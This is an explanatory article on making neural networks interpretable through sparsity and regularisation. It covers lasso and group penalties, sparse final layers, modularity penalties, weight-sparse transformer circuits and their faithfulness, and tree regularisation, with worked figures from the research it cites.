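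An L1 penalty can choose arbitrarily between correlated inputs. Suppose two inputs are identical and the outcome equals either one. Weights of 1 and 0 give perfect predictions, and so do 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5. The L1 penalty is 1 in each case, so it doesn't favour any of them. In real data, where the inputs are only nearly identical, chance differences can determine which input keeps a nonzero weight. A doctor who reads the model might conclude that a discarded blood test is irrelevant when it is as informative as the one the model uses. The squared penalty favours the even split because it is 0.5 there and 1 for the other two. The elastic net adds the two penalties to set some weights to zero while sharing weight among correlated inputs.

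Even in the prostate example, the lasso's choice of three inputs was less certain than it appears. When Robert Tibshirani refitted the lasso to 200 resampled versions of the data, the middle 90% of the coefficients for prostate weight, one of the three, included zero.

Proofs that the lasso finds the relevant inputs require strong assumptions. For example, the relevant inputs must not predict any irrelevant input too well, and every relevant effect must be large enough to detect. Ryan Tibshirani describes a weaker set of conditions as "unlikely to hold in any real problem" and impossible to check, and he calls the conditions for finding the relevant inputs even less believable.

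### What should be sparse?

An L1 penalty on every weight produces scattered zeros, which may not be where a reader needs them. Ten connections of strength 1 have an L1 penalty of 10 whether they all lead into one unit or each lead into a different unit, even though a reader has one unit to study in the first case and ten in the second.

The group lasso penalises weights in bundles. It adds up the length of each bundle, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights:

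Ω = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} w_i²)

If each bundle contains the weights into one unit, the penalty on the ten connections is √10, or about 3.2, when they share a unit and still 10 when each goes to a different unit. The proximal step shortens each bundle by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if its length is less than that amount. With a threshold of 1, a bundle (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (2.4, 3.2), and a bundle (0.3, 0.4) becomes (0, 0). *Differentiable Sparsification for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the method reduces to ordinary L1 when every bundle holds one weight. To eliminate inputs instead of units, a designer can bundle the weights that leave each input.

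A penalty can also apply to activations, the outputs of the units, so that only a few units are active for any one input. This is separate from having few weights. A network with dense weights may use five units for one image and a different five for the next, and a network with very few weights may have every unit active for every input. Early sparse autoencoders used an L1 penalty on activations to keep the number of active features small.

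### Sparse last layers

A designer can also make only the final layer sparse and leave the rest of the network dense. In most classifiers, this layer is linear and scores each class by a weighted sum of features computed by the earlier layers. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the features of trained networks fixed and used the elastic net to fit a new final layer. As in linear regression, the fitting problem is convex, and because they first put all the features on a common scale, rescaling in the earlier layers cannot lower the penalty.

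The last layer of ResNet-50, the image classifier from the pruning experiments, uses about two million weights to connect 2,048 features to ImageNet's thousand classes. Wong and colleagues found accurate layers that used only 20 to 30 features per class by fitting layers at many penalty strengths and choosing the sparsest one with accuracy within 5% of the best. Accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2% on ImageNet and from 83.3% to 77.4% on a set of ten types of scene, but rose from 72.7% to 77.1% for a classifier of insulting comments.

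They also tested the common shortcut of reading only a dense model's largest weights. They measured accuracy using only the top features, then using all the others.

| Task and last layer | All features | Top features only | Without the top features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (top 10), dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet (top 10), sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Film-review sentiment (top 5), dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
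| Film-review sentiment (top 5), sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

For sentiment, where guessing would score about 50%, the five largest weights in the dense layer are almost useless as a summary of the model, while the five largest in the sparse layer account for all of its accuracy. Sparsity also helped people predict the model's behaviour. People were shown pictures of five features and asked which of three images the layer would score highest. They were right 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the dense layer, where chance was 33%.

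The most convincing evidence comes from debugging. Wong and colleagues examined a language model that had learned to treat mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of a toxic comment, and a second version that other researchers had trained to remove this bias. With a sparse last layer, identity words no longer appeared among the features for toxicity in the second version. But they made up 43% of the words associated with the features for non-toxic comments, so the bias seemed to have reversed. To check, they added the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments. This changed the classification to non-toxic 74% of the time in the model with the sparse layer, and 62% of the time in the model with its original dense layer. Inspecting the sparse layer had therefore helped find a fault in the original model, which is the one in use.

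On ImageNet, people described what the images that most activated a feature had in common. Adding a chain-link fence to a photograph could make the classifier label it "baseball player", and adding water could change the label to "snorkel". More than 30% of the sparse model's errors could each be corrected by switching off a single feature. When people were shown a picture of the responsible feature, but not the labels, they judged it present in the misclassified image 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature.

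The L1 penalty makes the last step readable, but the features themselves remain as opaque as before. Wong and colleagues relied on separate tools to show what each feature responded to, and for standard image classifiers these tools often produce pictures that are hard to interpret. In the main paper they showed pictures from networks trained to resist adversarial inputs, which have more recognisable features but are less accurate (61.2% on ImageNet with the dense layer).

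### Sparse is not the same as modular

People understand large systems by dividing them into parts, and a network with few connections may still not divide neatly. Filan and colleagues treat a network as a graph and use an algorithm to sort its units into groups. They score the result with the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ_i (weight of connections leaving group i) / (weight of all connections at units in group i)

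The denominator counts each connection inside a group twice, once at each end. If there are two groups, each with internal connections that add up to 4, and the connections between them add up to 2, each group's fraction is 2/(2 × 4 + 2) = 2/10 and the n-cut is 0.4. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.2, which is roughly the share of connection weight that crosses between groups.

L1 penalties had inconsistent effects on modularity as measured by n-cut, where a lower score means a more modular network. In networks trained on handwritten digits and divided into 12 groups, an L1 penalty lowered the n-cut from 10.0 to 9.1. But when Filan and colleagues randomly shuffled each layer's weights, the average n-cut fell to 6.5, so the trained arrangement was much less modular than a random arrangement of the same weights. After pruning, the networks trained with L1 were less modular than those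 trained without it (10.1 against 8.9). When networks were trained to compute polynomials, L1 and pruning together produced more modular networks than pruning alone, but with eight times the error.

Filan and colleagues therefore penalised a lack of modularity directly. Gradient descent cannot reduce the n-cut, because it depends on a discrete choice of groups, so they used certain eigenvalues of a matrix built from the graph. A low k-th eigenvalue means that the graph splits easily into k pieces. In small networks trained on shrunken digit images, the penalty reduced the share of weight crossing boundaries between groups from about 84% to 74%, with no loss of accuracy. In pruned networks the share fell from 59% to 46%, but test accuracy also fell from 93.4% to 89.6%, a larger loss than the "little" they report. With nearly half the weight still crossing boundaries, it would be hard to study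 any one group on its own. They also found that starting training from clustered weights made fully connected networks more modular without reducing accuracy. Neither approach worked in convolutional networks, the usual design for images.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, changed the L1 penalty itself. They point out that swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, alters neither the loss nor the usual penalties. In a brain, by contrast, long connections take up space and energy. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives each unit a position and multiplies every absolute weight by the length of its connection:

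Ω = Σ d_ij · |w_ij|

An L1 penalty can be made to grow with the sideways distance between the units a weight connects. Setting the distance term to zero gives ordinary L1. In one setting, a weight of 1 adds 0.5 to the penalty if it connects units directly above one another and 1.5 if it also runs across half the width of the layer. Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections, so every 200 steps the algorithm also swaps pairs of units where this lowers the penalty.

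On a small regression problem, L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network with no clear modules, while the full method gave two separate modules and a lower test error. When trained to compute two formulas with different inputs, the network split into two unconnected parts. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the error on two of the three formula tasks rose at least eightfold.

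Modules that look independent can still depend on each other. A network that learned addition modulo 59 formed three modules, which Liu and colleagues compare to voters in a majority vote. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. If each module were usually right on its own, accuracy would stay high after the loss of one, so it seems more likely that each supplies a necessary part of the answer. The structure also depends on chance. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights noticeably changed the later layers. Liu and colleagues tested only toy problems and say it is unclear whether the method would work at larger scale.

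A third penalty, which has been used on language models, rewards a network for keeping its weight inside groups of units. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) assigns units to these groups arbitrarily before training. The score is the sum of the squared weights inside the groups divided by the sum of all squared weights in the layer, so a layer with one weight of 3 inside a group and one weight of 1 between groups scores 9/10. Because the score is a ratio, shrinking the whole layer does not improve it. With this penalty, a small transformer learned modular addition perfectly with no weight crossing between groups, and an image classifier needed fewer connections to recognise each class.

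It is less clear whether the groups do different jobs. The 2025 paper reports that they specialise; one group, for example, handled most pictures of trucks. But another abstract for the same project, from Golechha and colleagues, covers more language models and reports that the modular networks formed smaller circuits without specialising more in particular tasks. If so, the penalty makes a network easier to split into parts, but those parts may not correspond to anything a person could name.

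### Is sparsity a good stand-in for interpretability?

The simplest argument for sparsity is that nobody has to examine a connection whose weight is zero. Deleting that connection from a diagram involves no approximation, so a diagram of a sparse network shows what the network computes, whereas a separate explanation may be wrong. *NeurCAM* (2024), a paper on an interpretable method for grouping data, adds that a model often has to be both sparse and modular before a person can reproduce its predictions.

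An informal experiment posted on a research forum shows the limits of this argument. The experimenters pruned a small digit classifier from 26,432 weights to 539, leaving it with 90.5% accuracy, and drew every remaining operation as a graph. The graph had 963 nodes and was still too dense to follow. They then left the first layer unpruned and drew its weights as images, since each of those weights belongs to a pixel. This network kept 95% of its original weights and was more accurate (93.5%), yet its diagrams were much clearer. The number of weights was a poor guide to legibility because people can take in hundreds of weights at a glance when they form a picture.

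The clearer diagrams showed that the network gave the digit 2 a constant score, so it predicted 2 whenever the evidence against the other digits was strong enough. They also helped one reader notice that the network distinguished 7s from 1s partly by how close the stroke came to the bottom edge, which works only because the dataset's creators centred each digit by its centre of mass.

The experimenters had less success with a convolutional network. Pruning left it with 187 weights, but the graph for a single digit had 1,659 nodes. This is because a convolutional network applies the same few weights at every position in the image. An L1 penalty counts each of these weights once, however many times the network uses it.

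Small decision trees are rarely accurate enough for images and text, so a designer who knows which operations are readable usually can't just train one directly. A sparse last layer is a reasonable compromise because it keeps the learned features and simplifies only how the model combines them.

Whether sparsity helps depends on the reader's goal. A doctor who wants to order fewer tests needs a model with few inputs, however dense the rest of it is. An auditor looking for bias benefits most from a sparse last layer, which is the method here with the best evidence. Sparse activations suit someone investigating a single prediction, although the next prediction may involve different units. For a researcher tracing computations through a network, sparse weights help most when they also form modules and the network does not reuse them heavily.

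Simulating a whole prediction by hand is much harder to achieve. Liu and colleagues trained a network to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points, and it ended up with only six useful hidden units. They could write the entire model as a two-line formula, but the formula nests several exponential functions inside one another, so few people could work out a prediction without a calculator.

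## What happens when sparsity is enforced instead of encouraged?

An L1 penalty discourages non-zero weights, but how many remain depends on training. A designer can instead fix the number in advance, which makes sparsity a hard constraint. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with small language models at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero.

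Their models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. The positions in this list are called residual channels. Each layer reads from the channels and adds its results back to them. Attention layers contain heads, which move information between tokens. A head compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, and copies information, called the value, mostly from the tokens whose keys match best. MLP layers are made of ordinary units and process each token separately.

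A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one task, such as closing a quotation mark. In the circuits that Gao and colleagues draw, every node is a single unit or channel and every edge is a single non-zero weight.

### How training imposes the zeros

At every training step, the optimiser updates the weights. The algorithm then ranks the entries of each weight matrix by absolute value, keeps a share of the largest, and sets the rest to zero. The network starts out dense, and the share kept falls steadily to its target over the first half of training. This is magnitude pruning repeated at every step, so the network learns to work within the limit instead of losing weights it has come to depend on. A zeroed weight can return because the optimiser keeps updating it, and a large enough update will put it back among the largest.

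Suppose a matrix has the weights 0.8, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and only two may be nonzero. Enforcing this limit keeps the two largest in magnitude, leaving 0.8, −0.5, 0 and 0. Soft thresholding, the L1 version of this step, would leave 0.5, −0.2, 0 and 0 at a threshold of 0.3. It zeroes the same weights but also shrinks the other two. If the weights are instead 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, soft thresholding at the same threshold keeps all four, while the enforced limit still keeps only two, however much that raises the loss.

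Counting non-zero weights also avoids a weakness of the L1 penalty. Rescaling a unit's weights can lower the L1 penalty without setting any of them to zero, but it can't change how many are non-zero.

Gao and colleagues also allowed only a quarter of the activations in most places in the network to be non-zero at once. Each unit keeps at least four weights, which makes it less likely to stop responding altogether.

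### Finding the smallest circuit

A network with few weights per unit may still have millions of weights in total, so Gao and colleagues isolated the part of the network needed for each of 20 simple tasks. The models were trained on Python code, and each task was to choose between two continuations of a piece of code.

Each node had an on/off switch. Switching a node off froze it at its average activation over the training text, so it no longer carried information about the input. An optimiser adjusted the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. This soft penalty didn't fix how many nodes stayed on, so the last step was a search for the smallest number that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

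On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on its training text. The search ensures that a circuit is sufficient, because the circuit has to do the task with everything else frozen. But the full model might normally do the task some other way. To check, Gao and colleagues froze only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network running. Performance fell severely, so the circuits were also necessary.

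### One circuit in full

A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One unit in the first MLP layer is positive for both types of opening mark, so it indicates where the string began. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The final token's query is practically constant, so the head always attends to an opening mark and copies its type. The sign of the copied number then makes the matching closing mark more likely.

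A person could follow every step of this circuit, which comes close to simulatability for one narrow task. However, its four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Only some of its nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text.

A circuit for nested lists allows a stronger test. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and closes two lists instead of one if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average. Long lists did cause the full, unpruned model to close only one list, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The explanation predicted this mistake on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit, which is good evidence that it is right.

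### What enforced sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

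Making a model of a given size sparser gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making the model wider while holding the number of non-zero weights fixed reduced both circuit size and loss, since training had more places to put the same number of connections and each unit had fewer of them. But Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way. In a post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the expense a "terrible cost". He also considers having to train a new model a drawback, but accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

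### Reaching models that already exist

Sparse models that are too inefficient to use might still help explain the dense models people use, but the two can do the same task in different ways. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. They compared the ten most important groups of connections in the dense model's circuits with those in a model with 75% of its weights at zero. The overlap (shared groups as a fraction of all the groups in either list) was 0.16, about the level expected by chance. At other sparsity levels it was above chance.

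The overlap in attention heads was 0.03 when Sheng and Fu broke tied scores at random. It had appeared much higher, at 0.67, because many heads had tied scores and the software always broke ties in the same order.

To link the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between them at every layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back. The training loss penalises poor translations. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids, which run one model up to some layer and the other from there on.

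To test the bridges, the researchers gave both models a string with double quotation marks and changed the sparse model's "which mark" channel to its value for single marks. They used a bridge to translate this change and apply it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. These two hand-picked examples show that a bridge can find a direction in the dense model that affects the right behaviour, but the dense model may still compute that behaviour differently from the sparse one.

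Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model itself. They replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A · B, with at most K non-zero entries in A and B together

This creates a row of new units between A and B. Each unit reads from some of the layer's inputs and writes to some of its outputs. K is fixed, so sparsity is again a hard constraint. The algorithm chooses A and B to change the layer's outputs on a sample of text as little as possible.

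Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model. The resulting model had a loss of 3.90, which fell to 3.44 when they retrained the surviving values and left the zeros in place. A sparse model that they trained from scratch, with the same number of non-zero weights, reached 3.45. It needed 2.9 billion tokens of text, and the decomposition needed 21 million, less than 1% as many. (This leaves out the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in the first place, but anyone who wants to explain an existing model gets that training for free.)

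The decomposed model and the model trained from scratch had about equally compact circuits on two tasks. On two others, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch did little harm or even helped, while the decomposed model's circuits were still necessary. This is a promising result for a method that takes much less compute, but only about 68% of the weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. Yan and colleagues also warn that their units can interact and need not each have a single meaning.

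### Does the model really use these circuits?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on children's-style stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

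Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, finishing a sentence with "when" if it named a girl and "is" if it named a boy. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to learn the task. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes. So pruning can assemble a circuit for a task out of parts that the model uses for something else.

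Circuits for real tasks could also misrepresent the full model. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun must match the gender of the first name. Drori pruned one model 100 times using only sentences that named one boy and one girl, so choosing the opposite gender to the second name worked just as well. Many of the pruned circuits used this shortcut and were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender. The full model was still right 81% of the time on those sentences, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut.

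As Drori says, these faults lie in the pruning, not in sparse training. Drori also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits than freezing the nodes at their averages but may have made the circuits less faithful to the model. Gao and colleagues checked their string and bracket circuits by hand and tested the bracket explanation on the full model, so Drori's results do little to undermine those findings. The results cast more doubt on the 16-fold difference, because it is an average over automatically pruned circuits and nobody has yet shown that it holds with a method that rules out such shortcuts.

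### Can anyone explain a single weight?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study when each weight matters instead of looking for circuits. They set one weight to zero and find the places in a body of text where the model's predictions change most. They show these places to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python rules, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*", and use the best one as the explanation.

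A rule has to pass two checks. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it only where the rule holds reduces that increase to 1 unit, the rule's recovery is 90%. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't hold reduces the increase to 9 units, the inverse is 10%. A weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 75% and the inverse is at most 25%. A rule that is always true would pass both checks and explain nothing, so rules that hold at more than half of the positions in the text are also rejected.

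The tests covered the sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. The stricter figures come from rescoring each rule on ten new samples of text and counting only weights that passed reliably.

| Model | Non-zero weights that passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
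| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative, because both learned from the same stories. The sparse models did better even among weights with effects of similar size, so they did not score higher only because weights in dense models tend to have smaller effects, which are harder to measure. The exact percentages mean less than the ranking, because they shifted by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, while the ranking stayed the same.

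A rule of this kind describes when a weight matters but not what it does. For example, one unit in the Python model responds to numbers, and different incoming weights matter for numbers of one, two or three digits. That is more detail than the label "number unit" gives, but it doesn't explain what the network does with the information. The rules also use only nearby tokens, so some of the weights that failed may have a clear role that the rules can't express.

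### Enforcement or sheer sparsity?

The 16-fold result compares a model forced to be extremely sparse with one under no pressure to be sparse, so it can't separate the effect of enforcing sparsity from the effect of the high level of sparsity.

Gao and colleagues came closest to separating them in a small side experiment. They replaced the cut with a soft penalty on an estimate of the number of non-zero weights, and the loss was slightly higher than with enforcement at every level of sparsity. They also had to stop rewarding sparsity beyond a set point, because otherwise the network often switched off all its weights and stopped learning. However, the experiment measured only loss, and a penalty on the number of weights doesn't shrink the remaining weights as L1 does.

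A penalty can also produce extreme sparsity. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained existing language models to use fewer attention edges, which are links between tokens, not weights. They capped the loss rather than the number of edges, and an adaptive penalty coefficient removed as many edges as the cap allowed. In a model with seven billion weights, 0.44% of the edges remained, and the loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across several tasks and two models, circuits needed 5 to 97 times fewer edges.

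Draye and colleagues argue that fixing the number of edges would have worked worse. In GPT-2, their method left far fewer than one edge per token on average, so even keeping one edge per token would have been too many. The weights stayed dense, so the method is no substitute for the models of Gao and colleagues, but it shows that a soft penalty can produce strong sparsity.

Penalties and limits can also be combined. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) reports that adding a soft sparsity penalty to autoencoders with a fixed number of active features made them more interpretable without making their reconstructions worse.

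The evidence is clearer that the degree of sparsity matters. In Gao and colleagues' models, circuits shrank as the weights became sparser. Yan and colleagues also split a GPT-2 matrix into two dense matrices that reproduced it exactly. The circuits needed more edges than with sparse matrices, so new units alone were not enough to make the circuits as small. The most likely explanation is that most of the gain comes from having very few connections, and that a hard limit helps mainly by guaranteeing this.

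Even extreme sparsity leaves most of the network unexplained. Gao and colleagues found that concepts often remained spread over several nodes, and that the strength of a signal could matter as well as its presence. Six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without already knowing the task. On a stricter test, which examines single weights, 85% of the non-zero weights in their Python model have no reliable explanation.

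## How does tree regularisation work?

Sparsity can make a network's parts easier to inspect, but most sparse networks still require too much arithmetic to work out a prediction by hand. Tree regularisation, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2017, instead adds a penalty that grows with the number of yes-or-no tests a decision tree needs to reproduce the network's predictions. The weights can stay dense, as long as a person could get nearly the same predictions by following a small tree.

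Wu and colleagues presented the method at a conference in 2018 and extended it in a journal article in 2021. Most of their real data are medical, because doctors want to check the steps behind a prediction against what they know.

### From a network to a path length

The penalised measure is the average path length (APL), the mean number of tests that the tree applies to reach a prediction. Computing it for a network with weights θ takes four steps:

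1. Run the network on a set of reference examples from the training data, and round each predicted probability to yes or no.
2. Fit a decision tree to those rounded predictions. The correct answers play no part in this step.
3. Prune the tree by removing branches that do not help it match the network.
4. Count the tests each example goes through before it reaches a leaf, and average the counts.

Training then minimises L(θ) + λ · APL(θ). Craven and Shavlik also fitted trees to a network's predictions, but only after training had finished. Tree regularisation fits them repeatedly during training, and the result influences the weights.

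Suppose a mimic tree decides 60% of cases after one test and the other 40% after two. Its APL is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Wu and colleagues print their trees with the number of examples in each leaf, so a reader can calculate the APL of those trees in the same way. In one tree from a synthetic task, 2,546 of 5,000 examples need one test, 1,744 need two and 710 need three, which gives an APL of about 1.6.

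Another of their trees imitates a network that predicts whether intensive-care patients need mechanical ventilation. The tree contains seven tests, and its longest path uses six. But the first test, on a score of how conscious the patient is, decides the prediction for 67% of the 100,852 hourly records, so the APL is only about 1.8. About 2.5% of the records need six tests.

The APL also depends on how far the tree may grow. In the medical and speech experiments, every leaf had to hold at least 1,000 records. A tree with this limit cannot represent a rule that the network applies to only 200 records. The APL has no term for how closely the tree matches the network, so complicated behaviour in small groups of records adds nothing to the penalty. Wu and colleagues keep the tree's settings fixed throughout training, so a fall in the APL can't come from a change in those settings.

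### Why not count nodes?

Wu and colleagues chose path length over the number of nodes, a more obvious measure of a tree's size, because a person who simulates a prediction follows only one path and can ignore the rest of the tree. A node count would also penalise a tree that handles most cases quickly and needs more complex logic for a few outliers.

For example, suppose tree A has eight tests. The first settles 90% of cases, and the other 10% go through three of the remaining seven, so the average path length (APL) is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. Tree B has only three tests, but every case goes through two of them, so its APL is 2. A penalty on the number of nodes favours B, while a penalty on path length favours A.

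In the 2021 paper, Wu and colleagues tested both penalties on four standard datasets covering bank marketing, telescope signals, incomes and wine quality. The node penalty performed worse. As its strength increased, networks went from complex and accurate to simple and inaccurate, with few useful compromises between simplicity and accuracy. Node counts also varied more than path lengths, which made them harder to estimate during training.

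The average path length can hide long paths for rare cases. It can also fall because the network starts giving everyone in some group of patients the same answer. Wu and colleagues later fitted a separate tree to each group to prevent this.

### Why the penalty needs a second network

Gradient descent uses how much the penalty changes when a weight changes slightly. Such a change rarely shifts the predicted probabilities enough to turn a yes into a no, so the tree and its APL usually stay the same. When a prediction does flip, the fitting algorithm may choose different tests and the APL may jump. The penalty is therefore a series of flat steps, with no slope for training to follow.

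Wu and colleagues tried methods that don't need an exact gradient, such as estimating it from small perturbations or searching for better weights by trial and error. These methods either took too much computation or got stuck at different solutions depending on the starting weights.

Their solution was a path-length estimator, a second network that takes all the weights of the main network as its input and predicts the APL. Its output changes smoothly with those weights, so it has a gradient. To train it, they collect weight vectors θ_1, ..., θ_J, compute the true APL of each by fitting a tree, and minimise the squared error of the predictions:

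minimise over ξ: Σ_j (APL(θ_j) − Ω̂(θ_j, ξ))² + ε · ‖ξ‖²

ξ is the estimator's own weights, and Ω̂ is its prediction. The last term is a squared penalty that keeps ξ small. The main network trains with Ω̂ in place of the true APL, and the estimator trains alongside it.

The estimator's prediction problem is hard. In the first demonstration, the main network has hidden layers of 100, 100 and 10 units and about 11,000 weights. The estimator has 25 hidden units, each of which takes all 11,000 weights as input, so it has over 250,000 weights of its own. Wu and colleagues typically trained it on 50 examples for synthetic tasks and 100 for real ones. With so few examples, the estimator is unlikely to be accurate for weights very different from those in its training set.

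Early in training, the main network has passed through few sets of weights, so there are few examples for learning to estimate APL. Wu and colleagues therefore added randomly sampled weight vectors, and weights from several unpenalised networks started from different random values. Later in training, the old weights no longer resemble the current ones, so the researchers kept only examples from a moving window of recent epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). With these changes, the estimates followed the true APL much more closely, and the method worked on networks with hundreds of units.

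An inaccurate estimator can still push the main network in the wrong direction until the estimator is next retrained. According to the 2021 paper, tree regularisation therefore lacks the theoretical guarantees of L1 and L2 penalties. But anyone can check the result by fitting a tree to the finished network and computing its true APL.

The second network also makes training slower. On the speech task, an epoch took 3,977 seconds with the tree penalty and 2,116 with an L2 penalty. On the sepsis data, it took 2,015 seconds and 822, nearly two and a half times as long, although Wu and colleagues say that training with the tree penalty takes less than twice as long. These times include retraining the estimator. Retraining it only once every 25 epochs reduces the average on the speech task to 2,191 seconds per epoch, 4% more than with L2.

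The time it takes to find good settings may matter more. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, object that two interdependent networks need careful tuning as well as significant training time. Wu and colleagues show results for penalty strengths (λ) from 0.01 to 15,000 on a single small task, which gives some idea of the search involved.

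### What the penalty does to a decision boundary

The small task was to separate two classes of points in a square. Wu and colleagues drew 500 random points and labelled a point positive if it lay above the parabola y = 5(x − 0.5)² + 0.4. They then flipped 10% of the labels near the curve, so that a large network could easily overfit, and kept 30% of the points for testing.

They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Since one can fit a tree to any network, they could also compute the APL of networks trained with L1 and L2 penalties and compare all three penalties across many strengths.

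At an average path length (APL) between 0 and 5, the tree penalty gave a higher AUC than L1 or L2. Strong L1 and L2 penalties flattened the curved boundary into a nearly straight line, which separated the classes badly. The tree penalty produced a boundary with a few horizontal and vertical steps that roughly followed the parabola. A decision tree's boundaries can only be horizontal or vertical because each test compares one input with a threshold, such as "is x at most 0.4?".

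An L1 penalty can help make a network easier to approximate with a decision tree. Schaaf and colleagues explain that a unit with only one nonzero weight produces a line parallel to an axis, which suits a tree. But an L1 penalty on all the weights does not guarantee that every unit will end up with a single input.

The comparison favours the tree penalty because it is the only one of the three that trains the network to lower APL, the measure on the horizontal axis. The comparison shows that L1 and L2 are poor ways to get a low APL, but it doesn't show that they are poor ways to get an understandable model. Suppose the true rule were "x + y is greater than 1". A person could apply it with one addition, and a network could represent it with one unit. A tree would need many tests to approximate the diagonal line with a staircase, so the APL would be high and tree regularisation would push the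 network away from a rule that most people would find easy.

### A task with a known rule

Most of the experiments use sequences, such as a patient's hourly measurements. The main model is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps.

Wu and colleagues first tested tree regularisation on synthetic data with a known rule. They generated 100 sequences of 50 steps, with 14 on-or-off inputs at each step. The first seven inputs came from a signal process that moves between five hidden states, each of which makes some inputs more likely to be on. The other seven came from an unrelated noise process. The right answer was yes only when the signal process was in its first state and the first input was on.

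With λ = 1, the mimic tree had nine tests. With λ = 800 it had four, including one on a noise input, and with λ = 1,000 it had three. This last tree outputs yes if the first and fourth inputs are on and the fifth is off. These tests are sensible because the first hidden state never turns on the fifth input and few states turn on the fourth.

The 2021 paper overstates the result when it describes this tree as recovering "the true generative process". The first state turns the fourth input on only half the time, so the tree misses about half of the cases where the right answer is yes. It can't avoid this because it reads only the current step. The network has a memory and could work out the hidden state partly from earlier steps, but a tree of this kind can't show how the network uses that memory.

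On this task, tree-regularised networks reached an AUC near 0.9 at an APL of 10, while networks with L1 or L2 penalties reached it only at an APL over 25. These APL figures can't be literal counts of the questions a person would have to answer. The task has 14 yes-or-no inputs, and asking the same question twice adds nothing, so no path needs more than 14 tests. The ranking of the methods may well be right despite this.

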